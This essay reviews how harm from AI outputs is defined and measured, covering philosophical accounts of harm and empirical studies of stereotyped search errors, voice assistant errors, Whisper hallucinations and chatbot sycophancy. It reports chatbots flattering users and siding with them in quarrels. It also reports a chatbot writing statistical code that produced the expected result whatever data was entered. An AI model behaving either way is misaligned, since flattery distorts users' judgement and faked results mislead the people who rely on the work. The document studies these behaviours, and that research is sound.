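It is better to say that entrenchment can begin only when someone reads the output than to reply that the stories might have ended up in another model's training data. Their inclusion would have a real effect, but a second-order one, because it would come later, through that model's readers. In a chat, someone reads the output within seconds, so this amendment changes little, and the definitions of the three acts can remain as descriptions of how a competent reader would take the words.

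The amendment matters more for an auditor. Counting stereotyping outputs is counting harms only if generating them is enough to cause harm. If harm needs readers, the count gives only the number of opportunities for harm, and ten stereotyped stories in a popular schoolbook may be worse than 10,000 in a deleted file. Reading a stereotype doesn't necessarily entrench it either. A teacher might show a class one of the stories as an example of prejudice, and the pupils might become more critical of the stereotype. Corvi and colleagues build the link between act and entrenchment into their definitions but present no evidence about readers, so their scheme is more useful for identifying behaviour than for establishing that it did damage.

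### Harm as a change in how people think and feel

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) argue that representational harm lies in changes to how people think and feel about groups, including their own, when those changes can lead to physical, psychological, social or other injury. They collected definitions of representational harm from the research literature and found that almost all were based on observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination, which they consider only a symptom of the harm.

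Chien and Danks give the example of a loan applicant whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but still considers suitable for a loan. The applicant gets the money and so suffers no allocational harm. But if the label is wrong and leads the applicant to think less of themselves, they may have suffered a representational harm. In another example, from a real conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for some famous soccer stars and got a list of men, starting with Messi, Ronaldo and Neymar. Chien and Danks ask whether a girl who read this would become less likely to take up soccer, or would come to see it as a male pursuit.

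They offer these as questions to investigate and did not measure anyone's reaction. Psychologists already have suitable questionnaires, including a four-item scale of how competent a person feels, but researchers would have to give them before and after a conversation. Some effects might take years to appear, which would make them difficult to trace to a single output, such as a list of soccer players.

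Chien and Danks also object that existing definitions leave it unclear whether outputs cause inequality or merely reflect it. Their paper came out a year before that of Corvi and colleagues, but the objection applies to the later paper too. Identifying a sentence that presents a ranking as right, or gives a reason for it, does not explain how the sentence changes a reader or an institution. Corvi and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, with one cataloguing behaviour and the other its effects. This seems right, so long as nobody takes the behaviour as proof of the effect.

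The psychological view also has a gap, because a changed belief is not always a change for the worse. A girl who learns that few women earn a living from soccer may be discouraged, but the fact is relevant to her plans. Chien and Danks similarly accept that a system that links low education with low creditworthiness may describe the economy accurately, and that deleting the link could lead lenders to approve loans without the support that borrowers need. Their definition counts changes that can "result in harm", so it still needs an account of what harm is.

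Defining harm by its effect on people also makes it depend on the reader's temperament. If a chatbot insults two people with the same slur, and one is shaken and the other is not, then only the first has been harmed on this view. Many people would still say that the chatbot's maker owes both of them an apology.

### Harms and wrongs

In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) adopt the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between harming people and wronging them. To harm someone is to set back an interest, meaning anything whose condition leaves that person better or worse off, such as health, a tolerable environment or a degree of freedom. To wrong someone is to treat them unjustly, in a way that nobody could morally defend.

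Feinberg recognises that some experiences are unpleasant without being harmful. An undesirable thing, he writes, is "harmful only when its presence is sufficient to impede an interest". By this standard, a padded answer that irritates a reader for two seconds would not normally be harmful, but the same padding might be if it delayed a nurse in an emergency.

An automated layoff can harm someone without wronging her. Suppose a company has to cut staff and uses a system to help choose whom to lay off. If the system justifiably selects a particular employee, she loses her income, which is a serious setback, but nobody has treated her unjustly.

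Less often, people are wronged without being harmed. Diberardino and colleagues adapt a case from the ethicist John Banja, in which a qualified applicant applies to two companies. One company's hiring algorithm rejects him because he belongs to a legally protected group. The other offers him a job, which he gladly accepts. He disliked the first company so much that he would have turned down an offer from it. He has lost nothing he wanted, but the first company still discriminated against him. An investigator who looked only for lost income or lost opportunities would miss the discrimination.

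Diberardino and colleagues call harm a non-normative concept. This is true in the sense that one can report a setback without blaming anyone, just as an earthquake can injure people without wronging them. But deciding what counts as an interest still requires a judgement about what is good for people. They acknowledge that interests are partly subjective. Someone may have a stake in something that others find trivial. Someone else may have grown so used to poor treatment that she reports no setback where most people would see one, and a questionnaire about feelings would miss her loss.

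The distinction also clarifies Blodgett's argument about AAL. When a toxicity classifier removes a speaker's posts, the speaker loses an audience, which is a harm. Blodgett calls the removal unjust because of the long history of discrimination against AAL, and that injustice makes it a wrong as well. Someone could accept the harm and still dispute the injustice, and the two claims need different evidence.

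### Worse off than otherwise

A setback is measured against a baseline. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the most common way of choosing that baseline, the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an event is harmful overall for a person if it makes things go worse for that person than they would otherwise have gone. "Counterfactual" refers to the comparison with something that did not happen.

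Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, express this mathematically. They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, but the deaths have different causes. The figures for 1,000 patients are as follows.

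| | Survivors | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 500 | – | – |
| Gentle treatment | 800 | 300 | 0 |
| Risky treatment | 800 | 400 | 100 |

The risky treatment kills 200 people, of whom 100 would have died of the disease anyway and 100 would have lived without the treatment. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors prefer the gentle treatment because it avoids those 100 additional deaths. A system that learned only from survival rates could not tell the treatments apart, because their survival rates are the same.

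In simplified form, their measure of the harm that an action did in a particular case is

h = Σ P(y\*) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

Here y is what actually happened, and y\* is a possible outcome of the default action, which is the action chosen for comparison. U is how good an outcome is for the person, and P(y\*) is the probability of y\*, given everything known about the case. The sum runs over all possible outcomes of the default action. The "max" keeps only the outcomes in which the person would have been better off, so outcomes in which they would have been worse off don't reduce the harm. The formula for benefit is the same, except that it keeps only the outcomes in which the person would have been worse off. On average, benefit minus harm equals the difference in wellbeing between the action and the default.

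If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for the gentle treatment and 0.1 for the risky one. Decision-makers who want to avoid causing harm can subtract a multiple of the expected harm from an action's score. With a multiple of 1, the risky treatment's score drops from 0.8 to 0.7, while the gentle treatment's score stays at 0.8.

### Captions and the choice of baseline

The formula requires someone to name the default action. In an invented example, a deaf student watches a recorded lecture of 100 sentences with automatic captions that contain mistakes, and she follows 80 of them. With captions by a human transcriber, she would have followed those 80 and 15 more. With no captions, she would have followed 20 by lip-reading, including two that she misunderstood because the automatic captions got them wrong.

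| Automatic captions compared with | Sentences lost | Sentences gained | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| No captions | 2 | 62 | +60 |

The student, the lecture and the captions are the same in both rows. The automatic captions harmed her compared with human captions, but helped her a great deal compared with no captions. Even in the second comparison, the two misleading sentences remain a small harm. Someone who looked only at the net result would overlook them, even if one of them gave the date of the exam.

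Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default, and leave the choice to whoever asks the question. They use a well-known objection to the counterfactual account to show how this choice affects whether an act counts as harm. In the example, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, so she seems to have harmed him, although most people would say that she merely failed to do him a favour. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural default is for Alice to keep her clubs, and compared with that she has done nothing to Bob. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is that she hands the clubs over, so she harms him by refusing.

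The same reasoning applies to captions. A university that promised its deaf students human captions and then switched to software is like the shop assistant, while a hobbyist who adds automatic captions to videos that would otherwise have none is like the friend. This matches most people's intuitions, but if the baseline is what a student had a right to expect, we have to decide what the university owes her before we can say whether it harmed her. Under Feinberg's distinction, that is a question about wrongs.

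Reports of unequal service often use another baseline, the service other people get. If captions contain more errors for Scottish speakers than for English speakers, the Scottish speakers are worse off by that comparison, but they may still be better off than they would be with no captions. If so, when the baseline is no captions, the gap is a smaller benefit rather than a harm, though it may still be unjust. This supports treating quality of service as a matter of fairness between groups, and it suggests that calling every such gap a harm requires further argument.

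Chien and Danks favour measuring harm against a moral baseline rather than the status quo. They imagine a language model that presents only white or Asian men when someone asks what a computer scientist looks like. If its developer changes the answers to include women, men lose some encouragement, so the change harms them slightly relative to the status quo. But they were never entitled to that advantage, so they lose nothing relative to the moral baseline. Here too, whether the change counts as harm depends on a prior view about what people deserve.

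*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a different comparison, with a default level of wellbeing. An action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when an alternative would have left them better off. The student followed 80 sentences of the lecture with automatic captions and would have followed 95 with human ones, so the automatic captions harmed her if the default is 90 sentences, but not if it is 70. Beckers and colleagues consider disagreement about the default a strength of their definition, because it shows what people are arguing about. They describe a patient who dies after a diagnostic system overlooks an operable tumour. The family compares this with the diagnosis a human would have made. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than humans overall, and that one should compare the death only with what could have happened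 under the policy of using it.

For tools that advise an expert, a more obvious baseline is the expert working alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses this baseline, so a tool counts as harmful only in cases that the expert would have got right without it. This is a sensible minimum for a product that people can decline to use, but it is lenient on a poor tool if a better one was available for the same price.

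### Objections to the counterfactual account

Comparing what happened to someone with what would have happened otherwise can miss a harm when a second cause would have had the same effect. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the comparison absurdly implies that Alice did him no harm. Philosophers call this the preemption problem, and it matters for chatbots because rival products often make similar mistakes. If one chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a patient who would otherwise have got the same advice from another, neither company seems to have harmed him by this comparison.

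Richens and colleagues answer by holding the second cause fixed. Eve did not rob Bob, so they ask how he would have fared if Alice had left him alone and Eve had still done nothing. He would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him directly. Likewise, the other chatbot gave the patient no advice, so without the first one's answer he would not have taken the dose.

This reply cannot be applied mechanically. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes one dollar, and thereby stops a better thief from taking two, with a marksman who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet people tend to say that the thief harmed his victim and the marksman did not. Richens and colleagues hold the second cause fixed for the thief and let it vary for the marksman, and conclude that "harm" covers two different questions. That may be true, but they rely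 on a moral view of each case to decide which question to ask, so the formula will not settle disagreements about the case.

The definition of harm from Beckers and colleagues also has trouble with cases where a second cause would have led to the same outcome. In one example, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried to reach him, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. Richens and colleagues argue that, under this definition, the officer harmed the soldier, even though nothing he could have done would have saved him.

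Some philosophers would change the comparison. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that a situation raises a particular practical question, and that we should judge acts in light of the alternatives relevant to that question. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a historical baseline, which is how the person was faring before. That would explain why a student who used to have human captions is harmed when the university drops them, whatever it promised her. It has more difficulty explaining how the change harms a student who enrols the following year and never had them.

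Others doubt that there is a single thing to define. Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved concepts. Alastair Norcross holds that no act really harms anyone, and that talk of harm makes sense only relative to a comparison set by context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. The dispute matters less for language technology than it might seem, because both sides can agree that the student got 15 fewer sentences from the captions than a human transcriber would have provided.

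A deeper worry is that there may be no fact about what would otherwise have happened. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes involve chance, almost any event could have had wildly different alternatives. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, its value to a person would then range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Ignoring freakish alternatives avoids this result but requires a different theory. LSE doctoral student Adam Wingårdh goes further in a new paper, announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), arguing that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off.

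The man with bromide poisoning illustrates the difficulty, because without ChatGPT he might have kept using table salt, found the same idea on a website, or tried something worse. The probabilities in the formula do not fully answer Wingårdh, although they seem suited to such a case. Richens and colleagues use models in which every case has a definite outcome under each action, and probability expresses only our ignorance of that outcome. If no definite outcome exists, probability cannot be interpreted this way.

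Comparing groups can show harm without establishing what would have happened to any particular user. If people who use a chatbot for medical advice end up in hospital more often than similar people who do not, one can say that the chatbot made the group worse off. But an unchanged average cannot show that nobody was harmed. Two treatments can have the same survival rate even if one of them kills 100 people who would have lived without it.

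## What evidence shows that a faulty output harms someone?

A comparison between groups is informative only if the groups are alike to begin with. People who ask a chatbot about their medicines may be sicker than people who don't, so they might end up in hospital more often whatever the chatbot told them. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a faulty output and who sees a sound one. If enough people take part, a clear difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the output. Most of these experiments show people only a small amount of output, such as one page of search results or one short conversation.

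### Ovens, hair dryers and lipstick

In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai, Blodgett and a colleague (2024) tested whether stereotyped errors change what people think and do, or only how they feel. They used photo search, in which a program labels pictures with words. For example, a search for "oven" in a phone's album might return some pictures that contain no oven. If all of those pictures show women, the errors fit the stereotype that women do the cooking.

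Wang and colleagues asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with men or with women, to find out which errors reflect stereotypes. Each person judged only some of the objects. For 13 objects, such as handbags and ties, more than half of those asked saw a stereotype. Nobody saw one for 18 others, including carrots, traffic lights and keyboards, although earlier researchers had counted it as stereotyping when a program wrongly found keyboards in pictures of men.

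The participants also disagreed about which stereotypes do harm. Among the stereotypes about women used in the later experiments, the one about ovens was rated most harmful and the one about hair dryers least. When people explained why a stereotype was harmful, 40% of their reasons were that it discourages people from doing something (for example, a man who cooks dinner may lose respect), and 26% were that it tells people what they must do. When participants named a harmed group, women named women 79% of the time and men did so 67% of the time.

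In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues assigned 600 people, half of them women, to one of three search pages. Each page had eight pictures, five correct and three wrong. On the first page, the search word was "oven" and the wrong pictures showed women. On the second, the wrong pictures showed men. The third page had the same pictures as the first, but the search word was "bowl", which made the errors neutral instead of stereotyped. Every picture with an oven also had a bowl, and the wrong pictures had neither, so the same three pictures were wrong for both words. The researchers also ran a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

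They then looked for what they call pragmatic harm, meaning changes in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. They asked participants who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, and how warm and competent women are. They also asked about feelings towards women, such as respect, pity and envy, and about patronising forms of sexism. To observe behaviour, they had participants tag and caption new pictures, as online annotators do when preparing training data for other programs. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found none of the differences they had predicted.

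Results were different for experiential harm, the bad feelings that people report. In one study, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each kind of error. In a larger study, 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving 60 objects. Both studies used a scale from 0 to 9, and the table shows the extra harm people felt from errors that fit a stereotype.

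| Stereotyped errors compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral errors (100 people) | +1.06 | +0.18, possibly chance |
| Errors that go against the stereotype (100 people) | +0.73 | −0.16, possibly chance |
| Neutral errors (300 people) | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Errors that go against the stereotype (300 people) | +0.25 | −0.34 |

Women disliked stereotyped errors most in both studies. Men in the larger study felt worse about errors that went against a stereotype, especially errors involving things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man. Wang and colleagues suspect that this reflects anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people. They argue that developers should give such reactions less weight, and conclude that felt harm cannot be the only guide to which errors to fix. That conclusion is a moral judgement that no rating could have supplied. Treating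 every hurt feeling as a reason to change a product also needs an argument, just as Blodgett wants one before anyone calls a correlation wrong.

Asking people directly about harm may have led them to look for it, and the largest gap in the ratings was only about one point out of nine. Still, the pattern for women appeared twice, with different questions and objects.

The missing effect on beliefs and behaviour is harder to interpret, because an experiment of this size can only detect fairly large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, one needs roughly

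n = 16 / d²

people in each group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). If the 600 participants were spread evenly over the three pages, n was 200 and the smallest effect they could reliably detect was about 0.28. An effect a tenth of that size would need 20,000 people per group. So one page of stereotyped results probably does not change people's views of women very much, but a small change could easily have escaped notice. The experiment also covered only gender stereotypes among American adults online, with few or no non-binary participants.

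### Voice assistants that mishear Black users

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with Black speakers than with white speakers. If Black users feel worse after using one, they may have encountered more mistakes, or each mistake may have hurt them more. Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, separated these explanations by programming the mistakes in advance. They randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant with a high or low error rate, so the way a participant spoke did not affect how often the assistant failed.

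The errors that lowered Black participants' self-esteem and mood were therefore ones that white participants encountered just as often. Talat and Blodgett cite this drop as an example of psychological harm. Equalising the error rates for both groups would remove a gap in service, but each remaining error might still hurt Black users more. Wenzel and colleagues contrast their study of how errors affect people with earlier work on how speech recognisers perform. Their sample was small, with about 27 people in each combination of race and error rate if the groups were equal in size, and a single session cannot show how long the feelings last.

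Interviews reveal harms that a questionnaire about mood would miss. Jay Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 19 AAL speakers for *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities on African American Language Speakers* (2024). Many changed how they spoke so that the technology would understand them, an effort that nobody records. Mengesha, Sublewski and Tuennerman (2021) had already found that speech recognition failures had damaging psychological and behavioural effects on African American users.

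Some of the harm is financial. Georgia Tech describes research by a scholar named Harris on Black creators who relied on TikTok for a significant part of their income. The app's automatic captions mistranscribed their speech, so they typed captions by hand while speakers of standard American English could use the automatic ones. An auditor who checked only the finished videos' captions would miss the errors because the creators had already corrected them in their own time.

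Misheard speech can also be dangerous. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants*, a user describes being left not knowing where to go. The account comes from a follow-up project, *Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024), which looked for ways an assistant could make its failures less harmful, such as explaining an error without blaming the user. Interviews like these cannot show how common a problem is or what would have happened with a better recogniser, but they do show which losses to measure. The hours spent retyping captions, for example, would be easy to count.

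### Invented sentences in transcripts

A speech recogniser can also write down things that nobody said, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for hallucinations in the transcripts that OpenAI's Whisper produced from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings made for research on aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to produce or understand language. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they found that about 1% of the transcripts, from more than 13,000 clips, contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the audio, and that 38% of these hallucinations were harmful.

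Koenecke and colleagues counted text invented by Whisper as harmful if it perpetuated violence, made an inaccurate association or implied a false authority. In one clip, the speaker says only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, but Whisper's transcript adds a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. Out of 13,000 clips, about 130 would contain invented text, and about 50 would meet the criteria for harm, or four in every thousand clips.

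These criteria cover only what a sentence contains. Nobody in the study relied on a transcript, so the 38% is the share of inventions that could do harm, and the criteria may not identify the most dangerous ones. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), which describes a way to reduce the problem, notes that a reviewer can usually recognise and remove text that Whisper has invented in the middle of speech. A doctor would be unlikely to believe the invented text about a terror knife, but could more easily overlook a false statement that a patient had stopped taking her tablets, which could do more harm.

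According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in transcripts of recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity. People with aphasia pause more because they struggle to find words, so they are likely to have more false statements attributed to them than other speakers, and may find it harder to correct the errors.

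Most later studies have measured how often recognisers invent text when there is no speech, which is simpler because any word is an error. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that large-v3, one of the larger versions of Whisper, wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues got 86.88% for the same version in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), presumably because they used different sounds or settings. They cut the rate to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals. Newer recognisers have the problem too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them wrote text for between 25% and 36% of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for the paper's proposed system.

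These percentages are far higher than the 1% from 2024, but they measure something different. Much of the text that Whisper produces from noise consists of repeated acknowledgements, fillers, notes of applause and imitations of animal sounds. A stray "thank you" at the end of a transcript is undesirable but usually harmless. The later studies count inventions without sorting them by content, so a fall from 87% to 27% does not show whether the harmful ones became rarer.

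One follow-up, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), did check for harmful content. It tested a modified version of Whisper on the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had analysed. The modified version invented nothing harmful, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten recordings. This result is encouraging, but fresh recordings would be a stronger test, because a system can do well on the clips its predecessor got wrong and still fail on others.

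### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy, and many also use the term for a chatbot telling people that what they did was right.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy from chatbots changes what people intend to do. They first took 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong. Eleven chatbot models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

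Three experiments followed, two of which had appeared in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. In two of the three, participants imagined being the person in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the other, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves.

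| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The experiment with 804 participants varied tone separately from content. A warm, chatty reply and a dry one with the same content had similar effects on how people judged an imagined quarrel, so the difference came from the approval rather than the friendliness. Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not protect them from this effect. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

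People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use the same source again. If the replies did harm them, the output was harmful but desirable to its users, and a developer who relied on their ratings would produce more of it.

The live experiment compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, which had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups could therefore mean that approval made people more stubborn, that criticism made them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. No outsider had judged the quarrels in the live chats, so some participants may have been in the right, and for them a weaker urge to apologise would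 not be harmful. The evidence of harm is clearer in the imagined quarrels, where the forum's readers had blamed the writer, although participants had nothing real at stake. None of the experiments recorded whether anyone apologised to a real person.

In a newer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. Over that period, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, which seemed to explain much of their lower satisfaction.

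They did not, however, spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them, or become less willing to admit that they might be wrong. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one. The questions differed from those that Cheng and colleagues asked, so both results can be true, but this one adds to the suspicion that criticism accounts for part of the earlier gap. The drop of 0.19 points in satisfaction is small and reflects how people felt about their social lives, with no sign yet that their behavior changed.

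In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared decisions people made with and without a chatbot's advice. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much of three dollars to give to a stranger, or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, participants who leaned opposite ways should have ended up further apart after talking to it.

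The two sides' choices were closer together after a chat with the ordinary chatbot. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, about 0.81 after a chat with the ordinary chatbot, and about 1.00 after a chat with one told to be more supportive. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for a prediction, and 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation for the narrowing is that even a slanted adviser passes on useful facts, and that experienced users allow for the slant. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate. The extra flattery did some damage by cancelling most of the movement towards the middle, but it left people about where they would have been without a chat.

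The benefit may depend on whether the chatbot has information that the user lacks. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule, and a popular chatbot's ordinary replies made them more confident without bringing them closer to the answer. A quarrel with a friend is more like the hidden rule than the tax question, because the chatbot gets only the user's side. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users say that constant agreement made the feedback worthless or helped people justify cutting off relationships, while others valued it as emotional support.

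In these experiments, approving content changed people's judgements whatever the tone, so sycophancy is hard to dismiss as a matter of style. The experiments don't establish that people are worse off with an ordinary flattering chatbot than with no chatbot. For financial and factual decisions, the best evidence suggests they aren't. For personal conflicts, nobody has yet followed the people involved to see whether they reconciled.

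### Frogs and forgotten skills

Users themselves distinguish annoying outputs from dangerous ones. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used chatbots. Thirty-five students had encountered invented facts and 31 had encountered misunderstood requests, and they treated these errors as routine. They considered harmful output a separate category. Viana and colleagues define it as output that could tangibly damage the work, safety or professional standing of someone who acted on it. Twenty of the 36 students described such output.

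A student asked a chatbot how to sterilise laboratory specimens, and it advised treating live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. The student recognised the mistake, so no frogs were harmed. Viana and colleagues distinguish dangerous failures like this from ordinary ones by what a user can do afterwards. A user can recover from an ordinary failure by rewording the question, which takes a few minutes, but could not have undone the frogs' deaths. Dangerous failures also make people wonder whether they should have asked the chatbot at all, rather than just check its next answer.

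Whether the damage can be undone is a useful practical test that a developer could apply before release, but it shows how serious a harm is, not whether there is one. Lost minutes add up, and some harms can be put right with money or an apology. The figure of 20 also depends on who took part. Of the 21 native English speakers, 16 described harmful output, compared with only four of the 15 other participants.

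The definition leaves out some of the worst losses in the interviews. One doctoral student relied on ChatGPT to write statistical code and later found they had forgotten how to set up a basic data table. Around the same time, a graph stayed the same whatever data the student entered, because the chatbot had written code that generated the expected result. Viana and colleagues classify lost skills as "internal" risks rather than harm, yet this student was worse off in a way that matters for a research career. Each answer had seemed helpful for a long time, so a researcher who asked for a rating after every conversation would probably have found the student satisfied. Twenty students mentioned a decline in their thinking or skills, and 28 mentioned relying on the tools too much. These are self-reports, and only a comparison with similar students who did not use chatbots could show how much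 skill they lost.

### Effects that build up over years

The longest experiment described here lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the loss of satisfaction would grow, level off or fade over months of use. Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but anxious people may be more inclined to confide in a chatbot.

If one conversation shifts someone's attitude slightly, a thousand won't necessarily shift it a lot, because people can get used to an influence or learn to discount it. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence of this. After a chat, people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less. Harm can also build up, as with the student whose skills faded a little with every answer until a task came along that the chatbot could not do. A single-session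 experiment would miss both the adaptation and the build-up.

Wang and colleagues expect stereotyped errors to have slow, spread-out effects on beliefs, and recommend observing people over long periods. This is reasonable, but failing to find an effect is not evidence that one exists. It is plausible but so far unproven that stereotyped search results make people more sexist, though there is direct evidence that they upset many women.

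Other effects spread in ways that no participant sees. Developers train some newer speech recognisers on transcripts that Whisper produced, so an invented sentence in those transcripts can affect products whose users have never heard of Whisper. The annotators whom Wang and colleagues tested do the kind of work that produces training data, so a slight shift in how they label pictures could affect many other people.

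Random assignment is least helpful for studying changes that affect a whole society. Suppose chatbots made people less willing to apologise. Participants who never used one would still live among people who did, and would receive fewer apologies too, so comparing them with users would understate the harm. Researchers could instead compare towns or years with more and less chatbot use, but those also differ in many other ways.

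## How do evaluators and annotators decide that an output is harmful?

A company that wants to check 100,000 replies before a release cannot rely on experiments on people, which are slow and cover only a handful of outputs each, so it judges the text instead. It can pay annotators to read and label each reply, or run evaluators, which are programs that label replies automatically. Either way, the label "harmful" is a prediction from the words alone, and it depends on what the annotator or program counts as harm.

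### Measuring what nobody can observe

Nobody can observe harmfulness directly, so every test of it uses something observable as a stand-in, such as whether the output contains forbidden words or an annotator's rating from 1 to 5. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such an unobservable quantity a construct. Social status is also a construct, which researchers infer from things like income and education. If they look only at income, they will underestimate the status of an artist with a fortune and a small salary.

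A measure can itself cause harm if it is a poor stand-in for what it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach discuss programs meant to select the American patients with the greatest needs for extra care. Many of these programs predict each patient's future costs instead, because past costs are on record. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on white patients who were just as ill. In one program, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Even with perfectly accurate cost predictions, that program would have passed over people who needed help.

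A measure is reliable if it gives similar results each time, provided that the thing it measures has not changed. It is valid if it captures the intended concept. One respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, so that measure was unreliable. The cost predictions could be reliable year after year and still be invalid, because they did not measure need.

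Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate chatbots and similar systems should use methods from social science. They distinguish four levels that researchers tend to conflate, and illustrate them with text that demeans social groups.

| Level | In the example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that people might mean by "demeaning" |
| Systematised concept | Listed patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, applied to women, people over 40 and disabled people |
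| Measurement instrument | Annotators, their instructions and a rule for adding up the patterns they find |
| Measurement | The resulting count for each output |

Stating the definition separately lets people argue about it without reading code. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns leaves out slurs, and disabled people might object that it leaves out calling them "inspirational". Evaluators can also check the counts. If they rise and fall exactly with how hostile the text is, the instrument may be measuring hostility. Wallach and colleagues also want evaluators to consider what people will do with the results. A company that suppresses everything with a high count might block a disabled user who asks for help writing about her own life.

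Even an excellent instrument of this kind would count demeaning sentences, not the people they leave worse off.

### What the stereotype benchmarks measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, contain sets of similar sentences, only some of which fit a stereotype. The tester records which sentence a language model assigns a higher probability. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined these two benchmarks and two others and found that it was often unclear what they measured.

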